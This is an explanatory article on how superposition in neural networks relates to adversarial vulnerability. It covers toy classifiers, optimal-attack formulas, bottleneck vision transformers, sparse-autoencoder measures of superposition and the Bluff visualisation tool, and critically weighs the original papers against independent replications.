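For an input number $i$, the formula gives $\delta_i \propto v_i \cdot (w_k - w_j)$, where $v_i$ is the direction in which the network stores that number. In the trained networks, all the numbers in a class's block had nearly the same direction, which nearly matched the row $w_c$ used to read out that class. The attack therefore changes the evidence for each class $c$ roughly in proportion to $w_c \cdot (w_k - w_j)$.

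If the class directions are perpendicular, this is zero for every class except $j$ and $k$, so the attacker can only add evidence for $k$ and remove evidence for $j$. If the directions are also equally long, the scores are proportional to the sums of evidence, so the prediction changes only when the true class does. If the directions overlap, the attacker can also use evidence for unrelated classes. In one published example with seven classes in two dimensions, an attack on an input of class 2 makes the network predict class 6. The seemingly arbitrary changes to the evidence follow from the angles between the class directions.

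Rotating the narrow layer can make every neuron in it polysemantic, as in the 45° rotation of "cat face" and "car front", without making this network any easier to attack. A rotation $Q$ replaces $W_e$ with $QW_e$ and each $w_c$ with $Qw_c$, which leaves $g$ unchanged because $Q^TQ = I$.

### Same rank, different attacks

Earlier work linked adversarial vulnerability to low-rank weight matrices, whose outputs all lie in a space with few dimensions. To show that rank alone does not determine the attack, Stevinson and colleagues compare two networks with three classes in two dimensions. They differ only in the direction of class 3. For an attack from class 1 to class 2, $v_2 - v_1 = (-1, 1)$, and the formula gives these values:

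| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of class 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Direction of class 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Direction of class 3 | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| Relative change to class 1 evidence | −1 | −1 |
| Relative change to class 2 evidence | +1 | +1 |
| Relative change to class 3 evidence | 0 | −1.41 |
| Length of $g$ | 1.41 | 2 |

Both networks have rank 2 and use the whole plane. The attack does not change class 3 in network A, but in network B it changes class 3 more than either of the classes it is meant to swap. The same budget also moves the margin about 40% further in network B than in network A.

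The reverse attack, from class 2 to class 1, has the same values with opposite signs. Suppose an input has evidence (0.3, 1, 0) for the three classes, so its true class is 2, and the attacker has a budget of 0.4. In network B, the best attack changes the evidence to about (0.5, 0.8, 0.28). Class 2 still has the most evidence, but the layer's activity is now (0.7, 0.6), so class 1 scores 0.7 and class 2 only 0.6. Without the added evidence for class 3, the activity would have been (0.5, 0.8) and the attack would have failed.

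In network A, the same budget changes the evidence to about (0.58, 0.72, 0), which is not enough to put class 1 ahead of class 2. The network still gives the wrong answer, class 3, because the direction of class 3 lies between the other two and its score stays at 0.92 while the score of class 2 falls from 1 to 0.72. Stevinson and colleagues caution that the formula covers only one pair of classes, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the target class outscores every other class.

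### Comparing PGD with the formula

Stevinson and colleagues trained five networks of each size and attacked them using PGD with a strength of 0.2. They then measured the cosine similarity between PGD's changes and the best attack, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10, and 0.92 for 90 in 30. Random changes had a similarity of 0. Networks with a ReLU on the output gave the same similarities for the two larger sizes.

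This agreement is less surprising than it may look. In a linear network, the gradient of the usual classification loss is

$$\nabla_x L = W_e^T \sum_c p_c\,(w_c - w_j)$$

where $p_c$ is the probability the network gives to class $c$. It is a weighted sum of the best directions for each wrong class, so as soon as one wrong class dominates the others, PGD has to follow the formula. Shi and colleagues make a related point, that the formula by itself does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability. It holds for perpendicular directions too.

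Attacks that don't use the network's gradient are a harder test. In the networks with 90 classes, the similarity was 0.79 for SPSA, which estimates the gradient by trying small changes, and 0.55 for Square Attack, which searches without any gradient. Stevinson and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, but it suggests that the overlaps affect more than one kind of attack.

Independent researchers repeated the toy experiments in 2026 and confirmed the main results. In the replication, the similarity between PGD and the best attack rounded to 1.00 at all three sizes. The replicators think this is higher than in the original experiments because they kept running PGD after the prediction first changed, while the original experiments stopped at that point. The paper also has experiments on image classifiers, for which Second Look Research's *Bottleneck ViTs for superposition-driven adversarial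 vulnerability* provides 80 retrained vision transformers.

A stricter baseline used random changes that happened to fool the network. These had a similarity of 0.64 with the best attack for 6 classes, 0.43 for 30 and 0.21 for 90. Part of PGD's agreement with the best attack therefore comes from selecting attacks that succeed, especially in the smallest network, though PGD was well above this baseline in every network.

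When every class had its own dimension, the replicators' targeted attacks still matched the formula but didn't cross the decision boundary. A match with the formula therefore doesn't indicate superposition. Comparing attack success rates as the overlap changes gives better evidence.

### Why attacks transfer between networks

An attack made for one network often works on another that was trained separately. The rotation result could explain this, because two networks have the same best attacks if their class directions differ only by a rotation. It doesn't explain why separate training runs would produce the same angles between class directions.

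Stevinson and colleagues tested whether correlations in the data cause this. They trained networks on three kinds of input. In the first, all the evidence was independent. In the second, each class had a partner whose evidence appeared at the same time. In the third, the classes formed a circle, and neighbours tended to appear together. The researchers then compared the angles between class directions across 45 pairs of networks for each kind of data, and tried attacks from one network in each pair on the other.

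| Training data | Similarity of angles (6 classes, 2 dimensions) | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.18 | 5% |
| Paired | 0.47 | 33% |
| Circular | 0.92 | 98% |

With independent data, many arrangements work equally well and each network learns its own, so interference that an attack adds up in one network mostly cancels out in another. With circular data, nearly all the networks put the classes in the same order around the circle. Results for paired data varied widely (a standard deviation of 18 percentage points), as one might expect if the pairing fixes some of the angles and leaves the rest free.

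The replicators found the same trend, but with different magnitudes, which they attributed to different parameter choices. In the original account, correlated features (those that often appear together) become perpendicular, which keeps them from interfering with each other, but in the replication they tilted towards each other.

To find out why, the replicators varied the width of the layer and the probability that one partner appears when the other does. In wide layers, partners stayed nearly perpendicular or pointed away from each other, however strong the pairing. In a layer that was too narrow, stronger pairing brought partners closer together until each pair shared one direction and only about three directions remained. Elhage and colleagues had seen a similar collapse in their reconstruction networks. When a layer has too little room to represent two correlated features $a$ and $b$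 separately, the network keeps the combination $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and drops the difference between them.

Collapsed features make it hard to separate clean from attacked activity. If two features have exactly the same direction, it is impossible to tell from this layer alone which of them an attack has changed.

### Removing and increasing the overlap

When Stevinson and colleagues gave the layer as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any strength they tried. The theory predicts this result, given how they defined the true class. Shi and colleagues add that the test changes the number of dimensions per class, so it does not show what perpendicular directions would do in a network with more classes than dimensions.

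In another experiment, Stevinson and colleagues forced one class's direction to stay perpendicular to the rest during training, while the other classes' directions continued to overlap. Attacks between the overlapping classes then did not change the evidence for the isolated class.

They also kept the width fixed and added classes. Robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the network still classifies correctly under attack, fell steeply. The table gives their figures and those of the replication, for an attack strength of 0.2:

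| Classes per dimension | 2 dimensions, original | 2 dimensions, replication | 5 dimensions, original | 5 dimensions, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% | 100% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| 2 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 87.2% | 70.5% |
| 3 | 31.0% | 50.4% | 59.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 18.7% | 33.5% | 30.1% |

Not every value in the first row is 100%, although no attack succeeded in the earlier test. Robust accuracy is a different measure that probably also counts ordinary mistakes or attacks that change the true class as failures.

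Adding classes also adds more possible wrong answers, which could lower robust accuracy even if overlap had no effect. The table allows a rough comparison between eight classes in two dimensions and ten classes in five dimensions. Robust accuracy was 11.1% for the former and 87.2% for the latter in the original results, and 18.7% and 70.5% in the replication. The number of classes can't explain that gap, though the wider layer may help in ways other than reducing overlap.

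The individual figures are less reliable than the trend. The replicators trained for 20,000 steps instead of 5,000, which they think made their two-dimensional networks more robust. In five dimensions, their robust accuracy was lower than the original in three of the four settings, by almost 17 percentage points in one. They attribute this to a stronger attack, with random starting points, larger steps and five restarts. The original paper describes these settings, but the released code lacked them, so some of the original figures are probably too high. When the replicators ran the released code on five-dimensional networks, robust accuracy even rose from 95.0% to 97.0% between one and two classes per dimension.

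Stevinson and colleagues also conclude that a wider layer is more robust at the same number of classes per dimension. This seems doubtful, because their own first row and the second row of the replication show the opposite.

### Varying the sparsity

The link between overlap and attacks first appeared in networks that reconstruct their features instead of classifying them. Elhage and colleagues limited the attack to 10% of the average input's length. Gradient-based attacks worked poorly because, with very sparse features, a ReLU outputs zero about 99% of the time and then passes no gradient back, so Elhage and colleagues calculated the attacks directly. The input change that most alters the readout of feature $i$ is along row $i$ of $W^TW$, which is the bottleneck formula with a single readout direction instead of the difference between two. They tried this for every feature and kept the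 most harmful attack. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

A short calculation suggests why. If $n$ directions of length 1 are spread evenly over $m$ dimensions, each row of $W^TW$ has length $\sqrt{n/m}$. Ignoring the ReLU and the constant, an attack of length $\eta$ can therefore cause a squared error of $\eta^2\,n/m$ in one readout, which is proportional to the number of features per dimension.

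Gorton and Lewis repeated the experiment with 100 features in 20 dimensions. They trained 30 networks and controlled the amount of superposition by varying the sparsity of the data, with each feature present from 100% down to 10% of the time. The correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability to the calculated attacks was about 0.99.

Such a high correlation is less decisive than it looks, because sparsity drives both quantities, and any two quantities that rise steadily along the same sweep will correlate strongly. Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs being attacked. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should hide the effect rather than create it, because sparser inputs leave fewer ReLUs active for an attack to pass through.

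For their main results, Gorton and Lewis used a more ordinary attack, which adds a little noise to avoid zero gradients and then takes one gradient step. Vulnerability again rose with superposition, but there was a striking dip where the features formed antipodal pairs, in which two features point in opposite directions along each dimension. They don't explain the dip. One plausible reason is that a feature in such a pair overlaps with only one other, so the attacker can't add up many small overlaps. The kind of attack may also matter, since the 0.99 correlation for the calculated attacks makes a similar dip there unlikely.

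Using the same toy model, Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, found that the features that survived adversarial training had an average total interference near −1, the value for an antipodal pair, while the features the network dropped had higher values. This fits the idea that antipodal pairs are relatively safe, but Elimadi lists the reason for the preference as an open question.

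The number of features per dimension does not fully determine how vulnerable a network is. For example, the two three-class networks both have 1.5 classes per dimension, but the best attack is different for each. Gorton and Lewis likewise suspect that some patterns of overlap are easier to exploit than others.

They also drew one network's features as a graph, with links between overlapping features, and marked the ones active on clean and attacked inputs. A clean input activated a few features that interfered little with each other, while an attacked input activated many interfering features at once. In this toy network, the attack added weak activity in many features rather than simply replacing one small set of features with another, so a map that keeps only the most active units could easily miss this activity.

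### Sufficient, but not shown to be necessary

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but say they have not shown that it is necessary. Their task could not have shown this, because the true class is defined by a sum that a wide enough linear network can compute exactly, which leaves an attacker little to exploit except overlap. Nobody has such a formula for whether a photograph shows a cat, so an image classifier can also fail because it relies on fragile patterns in the data or draws its decision boundaries in the wrong place.

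Researchers disagree about how far to extend the toy results. Elhage and colleagues were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice, since there are other good explanations. Gorton and Lewis take seriously the possibility that it is the main cause, but they acknowledge that nobody can yet test this by varying superposition directly in a real network. If superposition were the main cause, one would expect adversarial training to reduce it everywhere, but *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports that adversarial training can increase it on simple tasks when the network has capacity to spare. Stevinson and colleagues expect an attack to use whichever weakness requires the smallest change to the input. They say this may be superposition in networks that are short of capacity and something else in other networks.

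## Training experiments: changing width or robustness and measuring overlap

Overlap is much harder to measure in a network that classifies photographs than in a toy network, because researchers don't have a full list of its features. Some therefore study only the class directions, which appear in the last layer's weights. Others use sparse autoencoders to estimate how much superposition a layer contains.

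### A bottleneck before the last layer

Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them much as a language model processes words. Their main dataset was CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They added a bottleneck just before the last layer that reduced the network's 384 numbers to 2, 3, 5 or 10, and they trained five networks at each width. As in the toy classifier, the last layer gives class $c$ the score $z_c = w_c \cdot h$, where $w_c$ is the direction of that class.

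With only two neurons for ten classes, clean and attacked images use the same two neurons whatever the attack does, so a map of active neurons is almost useless. The class directions can still show what the attack changed.

In the linear toy network, the best attack changes the evidence for each class in proportion to $w_c \cdot (w_t - w_s)$, where $s$ is the true class and $t$ is the class the attack reaches. A photograph has no separate block of evidence for each class, so Stevinson and colleagues compared two profiles with one number per class:

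$$r_c = w_c \cdot (w_t - w_s), \qquad a_c = \nabla_x z_c \cdot \delta$$

The latent profile $r$ depends only on the last layer's weights. It shows how each class's score would move if the attack pushed the activity along $w_t - w_s$. The input profile $a$ uses the gradient at the clean image to estimate how much the actual pixel changes $\delta$ raise each score.

For each successful attack, they calculated the correlation between the two profiles across the classes. They left out $s$ and $t$, since a successful attack lowers one and raises the other by definition. In one example, an attack that turned a truck into a car also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", as the latent profile predicted. The table gives the average correlations on CIFAR-10 for attacks that changed each pixel by at most 2 of 255 brightness levels. It also includes a ResNet-50, a convolutional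 network with a very different design:

| Bottleneck width | Correlation, vision transformer | Clean accuracy | Correlation, ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 58.7% | 0.80 | 94.5% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 79.0% | 0.69 | 96.6% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.4% | 0.46 | 96.3% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.3% | 0.33 | 97.2% |

The correlation also fell with width on the other datasets, though less steeply on those with many classes. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it fell from 0.52 to 0.33.

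The narrowest vision transformer misclassifies four in ten clean images, so its high correlation could be due to poor accuracy. Poor accuracy is an unlikely explanation for the ResNet-50, which shows the same trend but loses less than three percentage points of accuracy at a width of 2. The CIFAR-100 results are even better evidence, because the ResNet-50's clean accuracy stayed between 83.1% and 83.2% at all four widths while the correlation fell from 0.38 to 0.15.

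The geometry of a two-dimensional bottleneck can also produce a high correlation. By the chain rule, the input profile equals $a_c = w_c \cdot u$, where $u$ is, to a first approximation, the shift that the pixel changes cause in the bottleneck. Both profiles are therefore projections onto the same class directions, and the correlation mainly measures whether $u$ points the same way as $w_t - w_s$. Any shift that raises $t$ relative to $s$ lies within 90° of $w_t - w_s$. If such shifts were spread evenly over that half-circle, the average cosine would be $2/\pi$, or 0.64. Random changes that happened to fool the two-dimensional toy networks had the same average similarity to the best attack. The 0.89 should therefore be compared with 0.64 rather than zero, and it is still well above that baseline.

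At a width of 10, the ten classes can have perpendicular directions, which makes $r_c$ zero for every class except $s$ and $t$. The correlation then compares the attack with small leftover overlaps, so it would be weak for almost any attack. Some of the fall from 0.89 to 0.16 therefore comes from the measure itself.

Stevinson and colleagues also report the average absolute cosine between class directions. At a width of 2, it was 0.60 or 0.61 in vision transformers, ResNet-50s and MLP-Mixers. Ten directions spaced evenly around a circle give 0.61, so this figure mostly reflects the width the researchers chose.

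### Attack success at different widths

If overlap in the last layer were the main weakness, wider bottlenecks should make the vision transformers harder to fool. Stevinson and colleagues measured accuracy under attack in a separate comparison, along with accuracy on images with ordinary damage such as blur, noise and weather effects. Dividing accuracy under attack by clean accuracy gives the last column:

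| Bottleneck width | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on damaged images | Accuracy under attack | Correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% | 20% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% | 16% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% | 15% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% | 15% |

They argue that vulnerability is not simply a result of low capacity, because accuracy on damaged images rises and falls with clean accuracy while accuracy under attack hardly changes. That is a fair point, but the same figures fit poorly with their own theory. In the two-dimensional toy networks, robust accuracy collapsed as the number of classes per dimension rose from one to four. Here, going from one to five made almost no difference to robust accuracy, and the narrowest network kept a slightly larger share of its correct answers under attack. Width did change which other classes an attack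 disturbed.

One plausible reason is that the attack already finds enough weaknesses in the earlier layers, which the bottleneck does not change. Accuracy under attack is also very low at every width, so a weaker attack might reveal a difference.

An older experiment changed the number of dimensions in more of the network. *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2019) used ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 to test a claim that networks with low-rank weights are more robust. Adversarially trained networks had better robust accuracy when they were also trained to have a higher effective rank than when they were trained to have a lower one or given adversarial training alone. This fits the idea that layers with less room for their features are easier to attack, although changing the rank of the weights changes much more than the overlap between features.

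The bottleneck experiments also bear on why attacks transfer between networks. Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points arranged their classes similarly, for instance with "cat" nearer to "dog". But when Stevinson and colleagues started from a model pretrained on 14 million images, the classes ended up evenly spaced and in a different random order each time. They suggest that the shared arrangement comes from the classes a network confuses, and the pretrained model confused almost none. If so, the explanation for transfer in the toy networks, that separate training runs produce the same angles, wouldn't apply to the last layer of a very accurate classifier.

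### Weight decay without a bottleneck

Weight decay is a common training technique that keeps pulling the weights towards zero. Stevinson and colleagues used it on vision transformers that had no bottleneck, and estimated the effective dimension of the 384 numbers as the number of principal components needed to explain 95% of their variance:

| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
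| Effective dimension | 29 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Correlation between the profiles | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Strong weight decay had much the same effect as a bottleneck. The biggest jump in correlation, from 0.40 to 0.68, came when the effective dimension fell only from 10 to 9, so the number of dimensions is probably not the only factor. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that standard regularisation may accidentally create vulnerabilities. The correlation can't establish that, because it also rose steeply in the bottleneck experiment, where attacks did not become more successful.

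*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports an apparently opposite result. In its toy model, strong weight decay produced weak superposition and weak decay produced strong superposition. The two results are compatible because weight decay can change the number of features per dimension by reducing either quantity. The toy model has a fixed width and can drop features, so weight decay lowers the number of features. A ten-class image classifier must keep all its classes, so weight decay can only reduce the number of dimensions they occupy.

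### Adversarial training in toy networks

Gorton and Lewis instead made their toy networks robust, by retraining them on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs, and then looked for a change in overlap. At a given sparsity, the robust networks represented fewer features per dimension than the ordinary ones. In one pair they examined closely, the average interference in the robust network was half that in the ordinary one, and an attacked input activated about as few features as a clean one.

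This comparison avoids a weakness of the earlier sparsity experiment, because the features are equally sparse for both networks in a pair. However, it requires both networks to have finished training. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) found toy networks that seemed to use superposition after 1,500 training steps, although they had enough dimensions for every feature. After 8,000 steps, each feature had its own dimension. Gorton and Lewis trained their robust networks for 150,000 steps, so unfinished training is unlikely to explain the result for those networks.

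The robust networks had much the same arrangement of features as the ordinary ones, and many were more robust than their number of features per dimension would suggest. Adversarial training therefore seems to do more than remove features. Gorton and Lewis's informal explanation is that ordinary training minimises average interference, while adversarial training minimises worst-case interference.

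### Which features a robust network drops

Elimadi proposes a more specific mechanism, in which adversarial training makes a network abandon fragile features, leaving fewer to pack into the same space. The first test used the same kind of toy network at four levels of sparsity between 0.78 and 0.90, where robust networks dropped more features than ordinary ones every time. (Elimadi chose this range because outside it the two kinds of network behaved much alike.)

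For the second test, Elimadi decided in advance which features would be robust, multiplying the strengths of 30 randomly chosen features by 6 and those of the other 70 by 0.2. The robust networks dropped exactly the 70 weakened features at every level of sparsity, while ordinary networks dropped none at the two highest levels.

Much of this follows from the two multipliers. At a sparsity of 0.9, a typical input has a length of about 9.5, and the attacker may change it by a tenth of that, or 0.95. A weak feature that is present has a strength of about 0.19, so the allowed change is about five times what the attacker needs to fake or erase it. A strong feature has a strength of about 5.7, which the attacker can change by at most a sixth.

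The network also gains very little by keeping the weak features. Its only task is to reconstruct the input, and all 70 weak features together account for about 0.26% of the input's variance. Storing them gives an attacker extra ways to disturb the output, so dropping them is the obvious solution.

It is more surprising that ordinary networks kept all 70, but this result depends on a very low threshold. Elimadi counts a feature as represented if its column in $W$ is at least 0.01 long. The network multiplies a feature's own signal by the square of that length, so a feature at the threshold is output at one ten-thousandth of its strength. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* requires a squared length of at least 0.1, which is a thousand times higher. By that standard, the ordinary networks may have dropped some of the weak features too.

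The term "non-robust feature" comes from research on image classifiers, where it means a pattern that helps the network on clean images but that an attacker can easily reverse. Such a pattern can improve accuracy a lot, unlike the 70 weak features. Elimadi acknowledges that the toy version is only an approximation. An experiment would separate fragility from low amplitude if it gave all the features the same strength and let the attacker change only some of them.

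The higher interference that Elimadi found among the dropped features is harder to interpret. The paper gives the interference matrix as $G = WW^T$. Since $W$ has 20 rows for hidden units and 100 columns for features, $G$ is a 20-by-20 matrix of overlaps between hidden units. The overlaps between features are in $W^TW$, which is 100 by 100. The printed formula is probably a mistake, because a matrix with 20 rows can't supply separate values for 70 dropped features. The count of dropped features doesn't use the matrix, so the main result doesn't depend on it.

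The interference values have other problems. Elimadi normalises $W$ before calculating them. If this gives every column a length of 1, a dropped feature gets a full-length direction made mostly of noise left after training, and that direction's interference can hardly explain why the network dropped the feature. The kept features' totals near −1 don't necessarily mean that they form antipodal pairs, because three directions at 120° to each other also have totals of −1, as does any set of unit-length directions that add up to zero.

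### Reconstruction error as a measure of superposition

To test real networks, Gorton and Lewis used ResNet18s that another group had trained on ImageNet, one without adversarial training and others against attacks of increasing strength. They trained SAEs on the output of each of the four main stages, allowing 8, 16 or 32 SAE features to be active at a time. With the same number active, the SAEs reconstructed the activity of the more robust networks more accurately. (The paper gives the widths of these stages as 256 to 2,048, which fit a ResNet-50 better, since a ResNet-18 ends with 512.)

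Gorton and Lewis interpret the lower error as less superposition. They argue that a layer with more superposition has more features for the SAE to learn and more of them active at once, and that dense overlaps make features easier to confuse. They say they can't think of any other change in the network that would lower the error.

One candidate is a change in the number of dimensions the activity uses. An SAE that allows eight active features at a time can perfectly reconstruct any activity confined to eight dimensions, whether or not the network's own features overlap there. Robust training can change how many dimensions the activity uses. *Parseval Networks* (2017) introduced a method for training robust networks and compared it with other methods. One of those also improved robustness, but it squeezed the data into 0.4% of the available dimensions in the upper layers, while the Parseval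 networks used 81% and 56% in the same layers.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) interprets low error in the opposite way. It treats an SAE's ability to reach low error with few active features as a sign of *more* superposition, because a few directions can rebuild a sum of sparse features but not unstructured noise. Both interpretations can be right in their own setting, since this one compares sparse features with noise and the other compares two networks that both have features. But the error alone isn't enough to tell which comparison applies.

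SAEs can also reach a low error with the wrong features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), three types of SAE explained 67–73% of the variance in artificial data but recovered almost none of the known features. A fourth type, TopK, recovered nearly all of them when every feature was equally common. This partly supports Gorton and Lewis's use of TopK SAEs for their main comparison, but the features of real images are unlikely to be equally common.

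The result is therefore good evidence that adversarial training makes a network's activity easier to compress, and less superposition is one possible reason. Repeating the comparison with robust and ordinary networks whose activity has the same effective dimension would rule out the most obvious alternative, which is a difference in that dimension.

### Counting effective features

Bereska and colleagues, in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, use how evenly a layer spreads its activity over the SAE features instead of the reconstruction error. They add up how strongly each SAE feature responds over a large sample of inputs and divide by the total for all features, which gives a share $p_i$ for each one. The number of effective features $F$ is the exponential of the entropy of these shares, and the amount of superposition $\psi$ is that number divided by the layer's $N$ neurons:

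$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad F = e^H, \qquad \psi = \frac{F}{N}$$

If four SAE features have equal shares, $F$ is 4. If one has 97% of the total and the other three have 1% each, $F$ is only about 1.2. In a layer of two neurons, $\psi$ would be 2 in the first case and 0.6 in the second. Values above 1 are supposed to mean that the features must interfere with each other.

On 100 toy networks, the SAE-based measure correlated at 0.94 with reference values calculated from the networks' weights. It levelled off as the dictionary grew if the sparsity penalty was strong enough. With a weak penalty, it kept rising because the SAE split single features into several.

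Bereska and colleagues then applied the measure to networks that they had adversarially trained with PGD. These ranged from single-layer networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) to ResNet-18s for CIFAR-10. They varied the number of classes and the width of the networks, and compared each count with that of the same network trained without attacks:

| Network and task | Effective features after adversarial training |
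|---|---|
| Small networks, two classes | Up to twice as many |
| Small networks, ten classes | Up to 60% fewer |
| Narrowest single-layer networks (8 neurons) | Fewer, whatever the number of classes |
| Widest single-layer networks (512 neurons, or 64 in image networks) | More, even with ten classes |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, early layers | Up to 50% fewer |
| ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, late layers | Up to four times as many |

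In a ResNet-18 with a quarter of the usual width, the increase in the late layers disappeared. Bereska and colleagues conclude that a network adds defensive features when it has spare capacity and loses features when it is short of capacity. Across the small networks, they estimated that each step in difficulty (from two classes to three, then five, then ten) lowered the trend by 0.745 of the baseline count per unit of attack strength. At their strongest attack, 0.3, this is a reduction of about 22% of the baseline count per step.

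The exceptions included three-class networks, where mild adversarial training often increased the number of effective features and strong training reduced it. Some two-class networks also had fewer effective features than three-class ones. Bereska and colleagues have no explanation for these patterns and call their applications of the measure exploratory.

These results contradict the prediction that adversarial training always reduces superposition, but they are weaker evidence against the idea that superposition causes vulnerability. A wide network with an easy task may have far fewer effective features than neurons, so it could double its features and still keep them all perpendicular. The extra features would count against the causal idea only if they overlapped, and a feature count relative to the baseline doesn't measure overlap.

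The measure gives rare features little weight, even though superposition theory expects them to overlap most. The SAEs also used the same sparsity penalty, 0.1, for every network. If adversarial training makes a layer's activations larger, a fixed penalty becomes weaker relative to the reconstruction error, which inflates the count. Gorton and Lewis avoided this problem by rescaling each network's activity before training their SAEs.

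The two sets of results may be compatible. Gorton and Lewis's toy networks have five times as many features as dimensions, and their ResNet18s must separate 1,000 classes, so both may be short of capacity. Bereska and colleagues also found fewer features when capacity was short. A direct test would apply both measures to the same networks, which neither group did.

Bereska and colleagues also trained small networks with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Earlier work had found that dropout makes neurons more polysemantic because the network spreads each feature over several neurons, so the feature survives when one is off. But the number of effective features in these networks fell by up to half, perhaps because the extra copies left less room for other features. A network can therefore have more polysemantic neurons and less superposition, so clean and attacked images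 may share more neurons even as feature directions overlap less.

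## Comparing clean and attacked images neuron by neuron

To find out what an attack does to a particular photograph, researchers run the clean and attacked versions through the same network and compare the activations. Measures of superposition don't show this because they describe a whole layer. How much researchers can learn from the comparison depends on how the features share the neurons.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents "fur" along (0.8, 0.6) and "scales" along (0.6, 0.8). A clean photograph shows fur with strength 1. An attack reduces the fur to 0.4 and adds scales with strength 0.8, so the layer's activity becomes

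$$0.4\,(0.8,\ 0.6) + 0.8\,(0.6,\ 0.8) = (0.80,\ 0.88)$$

A later layer reads each feature by projecting the activity onto its direction:

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Fur readout | Scales readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Attacked image | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.17 | 1.18 |

The larger readout changes from fur to scales, but neuron 1's activation is 0.80 on both images. All of that activation comes from fur on the clean image, while 0.48 of it comes from scales on the attacked image. The fur readout rises even though there is less fur, because interference from scales adds to it.

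With two features and two neurons, one can solve for the strengths and recover 0.4 for fur and 0.8 for scales. But suppose the layer also represents "wheel" along (1, 0). Scales with strength 1.1 and wheel with strength 0.14 then give the same activity, (0.80, 0.88). The attack may have left some of the fur in place, or it may have removed all the fur and added a trace of wheel. Mixtures of the two fit equally well, for example fur 0.2, scales 0.95 and wheel 0.07. Choosing the sparsest explanation hardly helps, because the first two each use two features and their total strengths are close, at 1.20 and 1.24.

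If the rest of the network receives information about the image only through this layer, a successful attack must still change the activity of at least one neuron in it, because identical activity would lead to an identical prediction. But a summary of the layer's activity can omit or misrepresent that change.

### How Bluff builds its map

Bluff, the tool that Das and colleagues built to separate clean and attacked pathways, summarises the activity of InceptionV1 over many images. A user picks an original class and a target class. Bluff then uses clean images of both classes, along with images of the original class that a targeted PGD attack has caused InceptionV1 to classify as the target class. It uses a separate set of attacked images for each of ten attack strengths up to 0.5, measured by Euclidean length.

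For each image, Das and colleagues record each neuron's largest activation anywhere in the picture. They define a neuron's importance for a set of images as the median of these values over the set. In each of nine layers, they keep the ten most important neurons for each set of clean images and the five most important for each attack strength.

To score the connection between two neurons, they apply the connection's weights to the first neuron's grid of activations, take the largest result, and again take the median over the images. Activations in InceptionV1 are never negative, so a connection with only negative weights can't score above zero. The resulting map therefore shows excitation between neurons but largely omits suppression.

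Bluff sorts the selected neurons into four groups: those important only for the original class, only for the target class, for both classes, or only for attacked images. It can also highlight the neurons that the attack excites or inhibits most, based on the difference between the attacked and clean medians. In the fur-and-scales layer, this difference is +0.28 for neuron 2 and zero for neuron 1.

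The fourth group is the most interesting because its neurons seem to belong to neither class. A neuron is in this group if it ranks in the top five on attacked images and outside the top ten on both sets of clean images. A neuron that ranked eleventh on clean panda images could therefore qualify, and it may have been quite active on them. So the cut-offs don't establish Das and colleagues' description of these neurons as ones that images of the two classes do not activate.

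### Pandas, snakes and weak attacks

In one example, PGD makes the network classify images of giant pandas as armadillos. The attack excites neurons that Das and colleagues label "scales", "bumps" and "mesh", which match an armadillo's appearance. It also excites a "brown bird" neuron, perhaps because armadillos also have small, round, brown bodies.

Another attack makes the network classify images of diamondback snakes as vine snakes, which are green. As expected, it uses neurons for green leaves and green bumps, which are important for vine snakes, and neurons for snake-like features, which are important for both classes. But it also excites several neurons that respond to blue things, such as blue birds. Das and colleagues interpret these as an alternative route to the vine-snake neurons.

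The labels come from feature visualisations and patches of ordinary images that strongly activate each neuron. They describe what a neuron usually responds to, which may not be what it carries on an attacked image. Bluff can't show whether a "blue bird" neuron is then carrying the colour blue, some other concept that it also responds to, or interference that matches no concept in the picture.

Das and colleagues then compared a weak attack (strength 0.1) with a strong one (0.5). This time they looked at the 30% most activated neurons in each layer and counted the ones important only for attacked images:

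| Attack | Attack-only neurons, weak attack | Attack-only neurons, strong attack |
|---|---|---|
| Diamondback to vine snake | 28 | 9 |
| Ambulance to street sign | 42 | 16 |
| Panda to armadillo | 29 | 8 |

For the snakes, the 28 neurons responded to things as different as spider legs, blue birds and car hoods. Das and colleagues conclude that weak attacks work by "death by a thousand cuts", combining many unrelated features.

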